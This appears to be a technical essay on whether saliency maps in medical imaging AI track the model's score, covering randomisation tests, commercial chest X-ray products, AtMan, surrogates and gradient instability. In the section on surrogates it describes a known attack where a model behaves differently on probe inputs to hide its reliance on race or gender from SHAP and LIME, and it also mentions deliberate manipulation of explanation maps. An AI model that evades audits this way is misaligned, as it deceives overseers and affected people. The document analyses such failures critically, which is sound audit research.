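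Later work has accepted the result but disputed what it means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still lists guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails this kind of test. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps show which input information the network uses rather than a score for each pixel, and points out that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. The maps may therefore be useful to a developer, but they don't help a radiologist who wants to know why a score is high if the map would look the same for another finding.

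### The medical version

Arun and colleagues applied the randomisation test to chest X-rays as one of four criteria for evaluating eight saliency methods. They used 10,675 radiographs for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia. The following figures are from their 2020 preprint.

The first criterion was localisation, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This is higher when a map covers more of the diseased pixels and fewer others, and is 1 for a perfect map. The team compared the saliency maps with a network trained to outline or box the disease, and with a null baseline, which is a map made without the model's output for the image. The baseline here was the average of all the experts' outlines in the training and validation data, so it was the same for every patient.

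| Map | Pneumothorax, AUPRC | Pneumonia, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to localise | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the experts' outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI did significantly better on either dataset than the average outline, which is the same for every image. The other seven methods, including Grad-CAM, did no better than that outline, and some did much worse.

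For the second criterion, the team randomised the weights of an Inception v3 network step by step. Five of the eight methods failed for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed for both conditions. XRAI was the best at finding the disease, but it failed for both. A probable reason is that XRAI divides the image into regions before it ranks them, so the shapes on the map come from the radiograph even if the weights are random.

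The team also measured how well maps from a random network localised disease. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients localised better with a random network than with a trained one. Guided backpropagation and ordinary integrated gradients showed no significant difference between the two networks. A user who judged these maps by their overlap with the disease would have had no reason to prefer the trained model.

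The remaining criteria use SSIM to measure how similar the maps from different models are. Repeatability compares two separately trained networks of the same design, and reproducibility compares networks of two different designs. XRAI again scored best, with a repeatability of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, while SmoothGrad reached only 0.176 and 0.270. No method met all the criteria.

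High repeatability does not necessarily mean that a map is faithful to the model, however, since a fixed template would score a perfect 1. Two networks can also reach similar accuracy by relying on different parts of the image, and faithful maps of them ought to differ. XRAI localises well, is highly repeatable and changes little when the model's weights are randomised, which is roughly what one would expect from a map that depends heavily on the image and less on the model.

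### How far to trust a pass or a fail

The two main studies contradict each other. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed the randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues but passed the one by Arun and colleagues on both sets of radiographs. The input gradient passed the Adebayo test but failed the Arun test for pneumothorax. Both teams randomised the same type of network, so the different results must have more to do with the images or the scoring method.

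The scoring was certainly different. Arun and colleagues count a method as passing if the map of the randomised network is less similar to the original map than the maps of two randomly chosen images are to each other. This baseline is sensible because SSIM has no natural zero for saliency maps, but it sets a different standard for each method. As an invented example, suppose one method produces maps that look like the radiograph itself. Two chest X-rays look much alike, so two of its maps may have an SSIM of 0.90, and the method passes if randomisation lowers the similarity to 0.85. Another method produces speckled maps with an SSIM of 0.20 between patients. It fails if the similarity after randomisation is 0.25, although its map has changed almost beyond recognition. Guided backpropagation could pass and the input gradient fail in this way.

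The result also depends on the similarity measure. Integrated gradients look insensitive to the weights if we ignore the signs of the attributions and highly sensitive if we count them. On Inception v3, the SSIM of Grad-CAM stayed about as high as that of guided backpropagation, even though Adebayo and colleagues passed Grad-CAM and failed guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, which makes an otherwise unchanged map look completely different. They therefore compared each new map with both the original map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity.

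The images themselves can make saliency maps look alike. A handwritten digit from the standard test set is surrounded by black, so maps of a trained and a random network may both cover the digit because there is little else to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the surviving outlines were most prominent in such images. Radiographs are less extreme, but they too have dark margins and organs in predictable places.

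The order of randomisation also affects how much the maps should change. If the tester starts at the output, the lower layers keep their trained filters for most of the test and respond to the image exactly as before. Grad-CAM combines feature maps, so when only the final layer is random, the feature maps are intact and only their weights have changed, which makes some similarity legitimate. This doesn't explain the results for guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed almost the same whichever single layer the team randomised, and also when they randomised the whole network.

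Sixt and colleagues describe two alternatives that avoid some of these problems. The first compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. It leaves the trained network unchanged, so damaged weights cannot explain the result. But if both classes depend on the same part of the image, similar maps would be correct. The second feeds random relevance into a chosen layer and measures how similar the results become as they travel back to the image. This shows where a method loses information from later layers, but it works only for methods that pass relevance or gradients back through the network.

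A failure is more informative than a pass in any version of these tests, because a method that drew fresh random noise every time would pass. The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed the original tests, yet neither had a prediction-saliency correlation above 0.26 in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

The randomisation test requires access to the model's weights, so nobody outside the company can use it to check whether the vendor's prototype used a method like guided backpropagation. If it did, that alone could explain why its maps barely changed.

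### Maps of what all chest X-rays have in common

Even a method that uses the model can produce maps that mostly show what all images have in common. We can think of any map as the average map for that finding plus a deviation specific to the patient. If the average makes up most of the map, two patients' maps will look similar whatever scores the model gives them, and the map will often highlight the disease because it usually occurs in the same place.

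A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad found signs that attention maps can fail to reflect the vision-language models they are meant to explain. These models take an image and a question and answer in words. An attention map shows how heavily the model weights each part of the image while it writes its answer. MICCAI 2026, a conference on medical image computing, accepted the study. The New Indian Express reports that the team tested MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. All four are openly released models, not vendor tools.

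The researchers compared the maps with radiologists' markings on three public datasets and an additional group of patients with pneumothorax. According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"), on the Russian technology site iXBT, MAIRA-2 matched the markings best, followed by MedGemma and the two LLaVA models. But on typical cases, the maps were no more accurate than simple anatomical templates made from averaged data. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed localisation tied to the image only on atypical cases, where the finding differed noticeably from the average picture.

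The result for typical cases is less bad than it sounds, because even a perfect map could do little better than the template there. Suppose that 80 out of 100 radiographs show pneumonia at the base of the right lung and a template always marks that spot. The template is right on those 80 images, where a perfect map can only match it, and wrong on the other 20. The atypical cases are therefore a better test of the models, and on those cases two of the four did use the image. The typical cases still show that a high average overlap means little without a null baseline.

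The audit measures localisation, not tracking, although one observation is relevant to tracking. The New Indian Express quotes the principal investigator, Syed Faizan, as saying that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. Localisation got worse when the team removed the diagnostic information. If he is right, a map could change with the diagnosis without showing what led to it, because the model would only be marking where that disease usually occurs.

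In a reader study of 124 cases, two radiologists rated MedGemma's maps above MAIRA-2's, reversing the automatic ranking. The researchers suggest that a broader map may be more useful to radiologists because they also want to examine the area around an abnormality. With only two readers, the result is tentative, but it shows that ranking maps by overlap can give a different order from ranking them by plausibility.

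*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports a worse result for MedGemma. On 637 chest X-rays, only 3.7% of the base model's attention fell inside the box around the finding. A box shifted away from the finding contained 4.2%, and randomly placed boxes contained about 5%. Two conventional chest X-ray classifiers did much better in the same study. Their maps matched the radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled ones on every measure. So the weak results for attention maps do not necessarily apply to the kind of classifier Zhang and colleagues tested.

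*Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) compares a model's attention maps on two scans that lead it to different answers. The study selected pairs of scans, without and with contrast agent, for which the model answered the same question wrongly on the first scan and correctly on the second. On brain and breast MRI, the two maps had an average cosine similarity between 0.69 and 0.74, where 1 means the same pattern. This is compatible with maps that mostly show shared anatomy, but the similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline. Attention is never negative, which raises the cosine. For example, two unrelated maps of random values between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.75. Real attention is usually concentrated in fewer places, so its baseline is probably lower, but only a comparison with maps from unrelated patients could show by how much.

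## How can a product's design separate the map from the score?

Even when a saliency method responds properly to a model, a product that uses it may show a map that has little to do with the score on the screen. The software runs one or more networks on the radiograph, reduces their outputs to a score, computes a map, rescales it and sends the results to a viewer. Almost any of these steps can separate the map from the score. Manufacturers publish few details about them, so some of the problems can be traced to a named product and others are only possible.

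### A separate network for the location

Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, describe version 2.0 of Annalise CXR, a commercial product for chest X-rays, as three convolutional networks. The first recognises the view, the second classifies the findings, and the third segments them, outlining the area each one occupies. The team included people from the manufacturer, so the separate segmentation network is well documented. That network is the obvious source for an overlay, although the study doesn't confirm that the displayed overlay comes from it.

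Let $f$ be the classification network, which produces the score $f(x)$ for an image $x$, and let $g$ be the segmentation network, which produces the outline $g(x)$. If the two networks share no layers, replacing every weight in $f$ with a random number would not change the outline. The outline would therefore fail the randomisation test completely, even if both networks were excellent.

The two outputs will usually still agree, because both networks have learned about the same diseases. But the map can mislead readers when the classifier is wrong. In one of Tang and colleagues' cases, a catheter inserted on the left side ended in a vein under the right collarbone, and the model classified its position as satisfactory. A perfect outline of that catheter would have made the wrong answer look convincing. The study evaluates only the classification, so we don't know what the overlay showed.

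If a product draws a map on each image but calculates one score for the whole examination, a map can be right about its own image and still not match the score. The model in the same study makes one prediction per examination, and its test set had 4,568 images from 2,568 examinations. One patient had a feeding tube stuck in the oesophagus on the first image and correctly placed in the stomach on the second. Tang and colleagues think the second image led the model to miss the misplaced tube.

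A vendor that wants to show radiologists where to look has good reason to build a separate branch. In the tests by Arun and colleagues, a network trained to localise disease did better than every saliency method. Using such a network is fine if the product labels the result as a location. Sectra's marketplace listing for another chest X-ray product, *Lunit INSIGHT CXR*, describes the heatmap as location information for detected lesions and lists the abnormality score as a separate output, without claiming to explain why the score is high.

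In some designs, the two branches share their early layers. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes an internal prototype that both classifies and localises, trained on image labels and hand-drawn outlines. The shared layers mean that both outputs depend partly on the same processing of the image, but the branches may still use different features. If the classifier depends on one feature and the map on another, a change in the first affects only the score.

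The map's training data also matters. In *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology*, Watanabe, Ketabi and colleagues (2022) trained an open research model to classify chest X-rays and draw heatmaps, using recordings of where a radiologist looked. The heatmaps came to resemble the radiologist's gaze. This makes them plausible by design but doesn't show that the classifier used those areas, and the team did not measure explainability quantitatively.

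A product can also have more than one score. Lunit (2025) describes two engines in INSIGHT CXR4, one that detects abnormalities and one that computes a separate score for flagging normal images, which can lead to a pre-filled normal report. A heatmap of abnormalities cannot explain the second engine's score.

### One map for several scores

CAD4TB, a tuberculosis screening program from Delft Imaging, comes closest to a documented case of two scores sharing one map. The manufacturer's manual page, *CAD4TB*, describes a score from 0 to 100 and a heatmap of abnormal areas in the lungs. *Beyond accuracy* (Yunus, Pujitresnani and colleagues, 2026), which used version 7 at a hospital in Jakarta, describes two scores, the percentage of the lung that looks abnormal and a separate score for tuberculosis, but there is only one heatmap.

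One map can't track two scores that move independently. An old scar might cover 30% of the lung and barely raise the tuberculosis score, while a small new cavity covers 3% and raises it a lot. If a change to the image moves only one of the scores, the map fails to track one of them whether or not it changes.

According to Yunus and colleagues, the software makes the map by averaging "filter weights". They probably mean the filters' responses to the image, since learned weights are the same for every patient. An average of filter responses is class-independent, meaning it doesn't depend on which finding it is supposed to explain. Eigen-CAM, a published method, is also class-independent because it doesn't use any logits. It arranges the feature maps as the columns of a matrix $A$, finds the vector $v_1$ of length 1 for which $Av_1$ is longest, and displays $Av_1$.

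Suppose a network has two feature maps over four patches, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0). The logit for finding P is the sum of the first map's values plus a constant, and the logit for finding Q is the sum of the second map's values plus a constant.

| Method | Map for P | Map for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0) |
| Average of the feature maps | (2, 0, 1.5, 0) | (2, 0, 1.5, 0) |
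| Eigen-CAM | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |

Eigen-CAM displays the strongest pattern in the image, which for Q is the wrong patch. The average marks both patches for both findings. It also doesn't account for whether a filter raises or lowers the score. If the second filter responded to healthy tissue and lowered the score for P, patch 3 would still look warm on the map for P. This second problem can arise even with a single disease, as in the research system in *COVID-19 detection and heatmap generation in chest x-ray images*, which averages its last layer in much the same way.

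The case against CAD4TB is weaker than this example suggests. The description comes from users of the software, not from Delft Imaging. Yunus and colleagues also write that the tuberculosis score comes from "the average final weight of all layers". This is too vague to reproduce, but it may mean that the score and the map come from the same source, and if so, they could track each other fairly well. No manufacturer's description of the products discussed here mentions Eigen-CAM, so we know only that a vendor tool might use it.

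A product can also do the reverse and show one score for several maps. Suppose a worklist shows only a patient's highest score, and the overlay combines the maps for all findings. A patient has scores of 0.60 for a nodule and 0.55 for pneumothorax. If the pneumothorax score falls to 0.20, the worklist still shows 0.60, but a coloured area disappears from the image.

### A map from a different model

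Some products use two models in sequence. One is DataRobot's platform, which customers use to build their own image models. According to DataRobot's *Visual AI reference*, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and a second model turns the features into a prediction. The second model can be XGBoost, which adds up the results of many decision trees.

A map of the first network alone could easily fail to track the prediction. Suppose the second model outputs 0.9 if a certain feature is above 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. When the feature falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a map of that feature hardly changes, but the score drops from 0.9 to 0.1. When the feature falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the map fades visibly, but the score stays at 0.9. Ordinary Grad-CAM can't fix this, because decision trees have flat steps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

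DataRobot says its maps include the final model and scale to the target. The company bases them on Grad-CAM and on techniques that measure how the prediction changes when the data changes. This would tie the map to the score, but the reference contains no formula or test results to support the vendor's description.

An ensemble, which averages the scores of several networks, can cause a similar failure if the map comes from just one of them. Suppose three networks give scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, which average 0.75. After a change to the image, the first two scores fall to 0.20 and 0.15 while the third stays at 0.40. The average drops to 0.25, but a map from the third network may not change. For input gradients, averaging the networks' gradients solves this, because the result is the gradient of the average score. None of the manufacturers' descriptions discussed here covers an ensemble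 whose map comes from one member, so this too is only a possible design.

The same goes for a map from an older version of the model. The *Annalise Enterprise User Guide* (2024) lists version 3.5 of the viewer and version 3.7 of the backend in the same release. The manufacturer therefore numbers the components separately, though this does not show that a map and a score ever came from different models. A mismatch could happen if an update replaced the classifier but not the part that draws the map, or if the software stored a map and later recalculated only the score.

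Third-party viewers add another component that someone has to keep in sync. *Joining forces for pathology diagnostics with AI assistance* (Zerbe, Schwen and colleagues, 2024) describes EMPAIA, a prototype platform that ran 14 image analysis apps from eight companies by December 2023. The developers first planned one user interface for all the apps, but dropped the plan after feedback from regulatory experts, because companies usually validate a model together with the interface that displays its results. Each vendor can now supply its own interface. At the time of the paper, overlays with a value for every pixel were still a requested extension.

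### Surrogates can disagree

A surrogate model is a second model fitted to imitate the original, and the explanation comes from the surrogate. Outsiders often use one when they can't query the original freely. A vendor could also use one, for instance if its own model is too slow to query thousands of times per image, but none of the manufacturers discussed here describes doing so.

In the four-patch model from the first section, the score depends only on patch 1. Suppose that patches 1 and 2 are equally bright in all ordinary images. A surrogate that depends only on patch 2, with the same weight and bias, then predicts the score of every ordinary image perfectly, so testing on those images would not reveal that it uses the wrong patch. If a tester lowers only patch 1 from 0.9 to 0.1, the real score falls from 0.83 to 0.17, but the surrogate still outputs 0.83 and its map still marks patch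 2.

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, found this kind of disagreement in an audit of Amazon's product recommendations. They had no access to Amazon's system, so they trained five surrogate models on product listings collected from the site. The surrogates predicted the rankings with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.72. The team then applied SHAP and LIME, two common explanation methods that alter the inputs many times and attribute the change in the output to individual features. For the surrogate from the original audit by the news outlet The Markup, the most important feature was whether the product belonged to an Amazon brand, followed by its reviews. Another surrogate with the same accuracy ordered the features differently.

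A company could therefore dispute an unwelcome audit by blaming the choice of surrogate, or pick the surrogate with the most favorable explanation. The evidence is limited, though, because the data were product listings, not images, and Rawal and colleagues were promoting their own method, which needs no surrogate. Models with similar accuracy can also make different predictions. Two models that are each wrong 31% of the time could disagree on up to 62% of cases, so some of the difference in their explanations may be legitimate.

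Rawal and colleagues also repeated a known attack in which a model behaves differently on artificial inputs than on real ones. The model bases its decisions about real inputs on a sensitive attribute such as race or gender, but an explanation method that tests it with altered data finds a harmless feature instead. In nine of ten experiments, SHAP and LIME ranked the sensitive attribute first in at most 5% of cases. A vendor could in principle build such a system deliberately, although nothing suggests that any of the companies named here has done so.

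### What happens on the way to the screen

Preparing a saliency map for display can break its link to the score, even if the raw map follows the score perfectly. Raw saliency values may be tiny for one image and large for another, so software commonly rescales each map to use the full range of colours. It can divide each value by the map's maximum, or use min–max scaling, which subtracts the minimum and then divides by the range. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* applied min–max scaling to all its maps before displaying them or computing any metrics.

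Four very different maps can come out the same:

| Raw map | Processing | Displayed map |
|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.01, 0, 0) | Divide by the maximum | (1, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0, 0) | Divide by the maximum | (1, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| (0.50, 0.49, 0.48, 0.48) | Min–max scaling | (1, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0, 6) | Hide patch 4, then divide by the maximum | (1, 0.5, 0, 0) |

The first two images might have scores of 0.03 and 0.95. Their raw maps differ by a factor of 100, but the user sees the same red patch on both. In the third row, scaling gives an almost uniform map a clear hot spot.

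A fixed colour scale for all images would preserve the difference between the first two. Multiplying each scaled map by the score would also produce different maps, (0.03, 0.015, 0, 0) and (0.95, 0.475, 0, 0), but it would make even a fixed template track the score.

The last row shows the effect of an organ mask, which hides everything outside a chosen part of the body. Suppose patch 4 contains the letter a radiographer placed on the image to mark the patient's left side, and the model relies on it heavily. The mask hides patch 4, which is the best evidence that something is wrong, and the scaling then makes the remaining colours look strong. Yunus and colleagues report that CAD4TB displays its map only over the lungs. This hides nothing if the score also depends only on the lungs. Their description suggests that at least part of the analysis is restricted to the lungs, but doesn't make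 clear whether the tuberculosis score is.

The chest X-ray system in *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* applies its mask before classification, so the classifier receives only the lungs and the centre of the chest. A letter in the corner therefore can't affect the score unless it affects where the system draws the mask.

Thresholds also remove information. One view described in DataRobot's *Attention Maps* shows only the more important areas of the image and covers the rest with an opaque layer. Other products apply a threshold to the score. RSNA's catalogue entry *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* describes three interfaces for Annalise's algorithm, including one with an overlay that appeared only if the algorithm predicted a positive finding. If the threshold is 0.15, for example, an image that scores 0.14 has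 no map. An image that scores 0.16 has one, and after scaling it may look as intense as the map for a score of 0.95.

Lunit's triage software reduces the score to two values, sending the workstation either "flag" or a blank, according to a US regulatory summary reproduced by Innolitics. A customer who sees only the flag can't tell whether the underlying score was just above the threshold or close to 1, and so can't measure how well any map tracks it.

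Smoothing can move the map's hottest point. For example, averaging each cell in the row (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) with its immediate neighbours, and counting anything beyond the ends as zero, gives (0.33, 0.33, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33). The map now peaks in the middle cell, where the original value was 0.

### AtMan: a map made from changes in the output

Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, offers an explanation function designed so that the map depends on the model's output. It uses a method called AtMan, short for attention manipulation, which works on transformers. These models divide text or images into pieces called tokens and use attention scores to set how much each token draws on the others. According to the company's product documentation, *Explainability*, the software suppresses parts of the prompt and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes.

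Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, give the details. Let $H$ be the matrix of attention scores before the model converts them into proportions. To suppress token $i$, the software multiplies its column of $H$ by $1-f$ in every layer, with $f = 0.9$. If the answer is a single token, its relevance value $E_i$ is

$$\widetilde{H}_{\cdot i} = (1-f)\,H_{\cdot i}, \qquad E_i = L_{-i} - L = \ln\frac{p}{p_{-i}}$$

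Here $L$ is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the answer's probability, and the subscript $-i$ marks the values after suppression. If suppressing a token lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the token's relevance is ln 4, or about 1.39. In the developers' example, the model has to continue "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with "fries", and "burgers" is the most influential word.

Objects in an image usually cover several tokens, so suppressing just one may have little effect. AtMan therefore also suppresses tokens whose cosine similarity $s$ to the chosen token is at least 0.7, multiplying their attention scores by $1 - fs$. With $f = 0.9$, a token with a similarity of 0.8 gets a factor of 0.28.

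The developers compared the maps with human labels. The labels mark the answer in the text for SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts, and the object in the photograph for OpenImages. The table gives the mean average precision in per cent, which is higher when a method ranks labelled tokens above unlabelled ones.

| Method | SQuAD | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
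| Gradient × input | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Grad-CAM | not reported | 55.2 |
| Chefer's method, a gradient method for transformers | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |

AtMan scored highest on both images and text, though only narrowly on text. The labelled object covered 56% of the picture on average, so a random ranking would probably score somewhere near 56, about the same as Grad-CAM. This makes AtMan's image result less impressive. On SQuAD, the labels covered only about 3 of 153 tokens, so all the scores there are far above chance. AtMan took between one and three seconds to explain an image, roughly ten times as long as Chefer's method, but used little more memory than the model needs to run.

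These figures come from the developers, not an independent test, and they measure localisation rather than how well AtMan tracks the output. The formula itself allows some separation between the map and the score. If the probability is only 0.08 and falls to 0.02 after suppression, the relevance is again ln 4, so a model could be ten times less confident in an answer and have the same map.

Suppressing a token can increase the attention it receives. Attention scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by 0.1 moves it up towards zero. Suppose the model divides its attention between two tokens with scores of −3 and 0. The first receives about 5% of the attention. After suppression, its score is −0.3 and its share rises to about 43%.

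Like occlusion, AtMan can also undervalue redundant evidence. If a model can recognise a pneumothorax from either the edge of the collapsed lung or the chest drain, suppressing one leaves the other, so the probability may hardly fall and both may get low values. The similarity rule doesn't help much if the model represents the two differently.

Aleph Alpha also suggests using the values to detect made-up answers. In the documentation's example, the model answers a question from its general knowledge and the supplied text contributes nothing, which the company takes as a sign of hallucination. But low values only suggest that the model did not use the text, and an answer from general knowledge can still be correct.

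## Why can small changes to an image separate the map from the score?

Even if a product computes its saliency map and its score with the same network, a small change to the image can alter one without altering the other, because they are different functions of the image.

A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values. Keeping the score constant places one condition on them, so there are still 50,175 independent ways to make a small change to the image. A map that tracked the score perfectly would have to stay the same under all of them. Keeping a 7 by 7 map constant places at most 49 conditions on the values, which leaves at least 50,127 ways to change the image, and the score may respond to any of them. Training usually does nothing to make the map track the score, because it only adjusts the network to produce correct scores.

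Someone can change an image in a way that separates the map from the score without access to the model's internals, and without meaning to. A lower X-ray dose or a slight turn of the patient alters thousands of pixels, and the map and the score need not respond in the same way. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan covered random parts of images and recorded how strongly the score and the map each reacted. In a picture of a deer, the score was most sensitive to the head and the front of the body, but the maps from four of six methods were also sensitive to the background above the animal.

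### A map that moves while the score stays put

Suppose a model has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with brightness between 0 and 1, and this output:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 0.05\,\sin(100\,x_2)$$

The first pixel largely determines the output, and the second adds a ripple of at most 0.05 in either direction. The input gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and $5\cos(100\,x_2)$ for $x_2$. The table also gives the integrated gradients.

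| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score | Input gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | (1, 5) | (0.50, 0) |
| 0.50 | 0.0314 | 0.50 | (1, −5) | (0.50, 0) |
| 0.45 | 0.0157 | 0.50 | (1, 0) | (0.45, 0.05) |

Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.0314, about 8 grey levels in an ordinary image file, changes its gradient from 5 to −5 while the score stays at 0.50. A map that shows only the gradient's size would not show this reversal, but it would still change for the image in the last row, where the gradient for $x_2$ is zero.

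The ripple is low but steep, and a gradient measures only steepness. At $x_2 = 0$, it makes $x_2$ look five times as important as $x_1$, although $x_2$ can never change the score by more than 0.1. Integrated gradients do better here because they add up the slope over the whole path. They aren't stable in general, though, since Zhang and colleagues changed those maps too.

How fast a gradient can change depends on the function's curvature, which is given by its second derivatives. In this example the curvature reaches 500, so a step of 0.0314 can change the gradient by at most 500 × 0.0314 = 15.7. The actual change is 10. If the ripple were $0.05\sin(10\,x_2)$, just as high but ten times as wide, the curvature would be at most 5 and the same step could change the gradient by no more than 0.16. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*,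 prove the general rule. If the curvature never exceeds $H^*$, then moving from image $x$ to image $x'$ along a path of length $L$ changes the gradient by at most

$$\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x') \rVert \le H^{*} L$$

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) had already described the geometry of the case where the score stays constant. All images with the same score form a surface, much as all points at the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the direction of steepest ascent is perpendicular to a contour line. If the contour is nearly straight, that direction hardly changes along it, but if the contour winds, the direction swings from side to side. In the two-pixel example, the gradient turns by 157 degrees between the first two images. The 2019 paper proves that the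 gradient's direction can change by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface.

Networks with ReLU have especially sharp bends. Their gradient is constant within each region of the input space and jumps at the borders between regions. For the function ReLU($x$ − 0.5), raising $x$ from 0.499 to 0.501 moves the output from 0 to 0.001, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 1. The 2019 theorem covers softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, and its bound gets looser as softplus gets closer to ReLU.

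These theorems show how far a map could move, but not how far it will move when someone takes a slightly different picture. The 2020 study tested this by adding random noise to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% to 2.5% of the brightness range lowered the network's accuracy only mildly but made the maps much less similar to the original maps. Dombrowski and colleagues also showed in 2019 that people can deliberately manipulate explanation maps while keeping the network's output almost the same.

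### A coarse map that misses what moves the score

When software enlarges a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid to cover a 224-pixel image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The edge of a collapsed lung may be a line only a pixel or two wide at this size. The enlarged map can mark the square that contains the line, but it cannot show whether the model responded to the line or to something else in that square.

Coarseness can also hide the fact that the score has changed. Take a network that averages each final feature map over all positions, as ResNet and DenseNet do, and let $M_i$ be the Grad-CAM value of cell $i$ before ReLU removes the negative values. The 49 cells then add up to the logit $z$, apart from a constant $b$:

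$$z = b + \sum_{i=1}^{49} M_i$$

Any change in the logit must therefore appear somewhere in the raw grid, but it may be spread so thinly that nobody would notice. In this invented example, $b$ is −6.5 and every cell falls by 0.08:

| | Each of 4 warm cells | Each of 45 other cells | Sum | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 0.10 | 8.50 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| After | 0.92 | 0.02 | 4.58 | −1.92 | 0.13 |

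The score drops from 0.88 to 0.13, but the same four cells stay warm and lose only 8% of their value. If the product rescales its maps, the warm cells won't show even that loss. Fine grain across the whole radiograph, such as extra noise from a lower dose, could in principle have this effect because every cell would respond a little.

ReLU can hide a change completely. Suppose that in the "before" image one of the 45 other cells is at 0 instead of 0.10, which makes the logit 1.90 and the score 0.87. Evidence against the finding then appears in that cell and lowers its raw value to −3. The logit falls to −1.10 and the score to 0.25, but ReLU sets the −3 to 0, so the map does not change. Grad-CAM has worked as designed, because it shows only evidence in favour of the finding.

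### Why one model's weak points can be another's

Models trained on similar data are often sensitive to the same features. If a certain texture or a chest drain helps predict a disease in the training images, separately trained networks are likely to learn to use it. An image change that weakens this feature can then lower all their scores, which probably explains why the alterations that Zhang and colleagues found using their own models also lowered the prototype's accuracy.

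Two models are rarely sensitive to exactly the same changes. Suppose one model gives four patches the weights (4, 1, 0, 0) and another gives them (3, 0, 1, 0). Darkening patch 1 by 0.5 lowers the first model's logit by 2 and the second's by 1.5, but darkening patch 2 affects only the first model. A change found on one model may therefore have a weaker effect on another, or none. Even if both scores respond to a change, the maps may respond differently, especially if the vendor computes its map by a different method.

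### What rotation, noise and other ordinary changes do

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested how maps respond to ordinary changes in about 70,000 everyday photographs. They used four networks and four explanation methods: Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients using random samples. They made five altered versions of each photograph: one rotated by 15 degrees, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, one brightened by half, one with added random noise and one heavily compressed as a JPEG.

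A map ought to change when the prediction does, so the study compared maps only if the network's top answer stayed the same. The stability score is the average of three measures: SSIM, a rank correlation over all positions, and the overlap between the 100 highest values on each map. It is 1 for identical maps. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives separate results for each change. These are the averages over the four networks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection:

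| Method | Rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The table leaves out the other three changes because almost no image pairs passed the filter. On ImageNet, the top answer stayed the same for 36% to 68% of rotated images and 70% to 73% of noisy ones, depending on the network, but for fewer than 0.1% of shifted, brightened or compressed images. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how maps respond to a shift or a change in brightness. The 0.1% figure is also suspiciously low, since small shifts usually have little effect on the predictions of networks of this kind, so there may have been an error in the image processing. The main paper and the supplement also give different values for Grad-CAM's overall stability on ImageNet (0.72 against an average of 0.81),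 although the ranking of the methods is the same in both.

The rotation results have a problem of their own. If the image turns, the map should turn with it. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, write this condition, called equivariance, as

$$A(t(x)) \approx t(A(x))$$

where $A$ computes the map and $t$ rotates or flips a picture. *DAVE* (2026) uses the same criterion for small spatial changes. Judging by its formulas, however, the stability study compared the two maps without turning the second one back. A warm spot 80 pixels from the centre moves by about 21 pixels when the image rotates by 15 degrees, so even a map that followed the image perfectly would lose points. The broad blobs of Grad-CAM still overlap after such a move, because 21 pixels is less than the width of one cell. The fine speckles of integrated gradients mostly don't.

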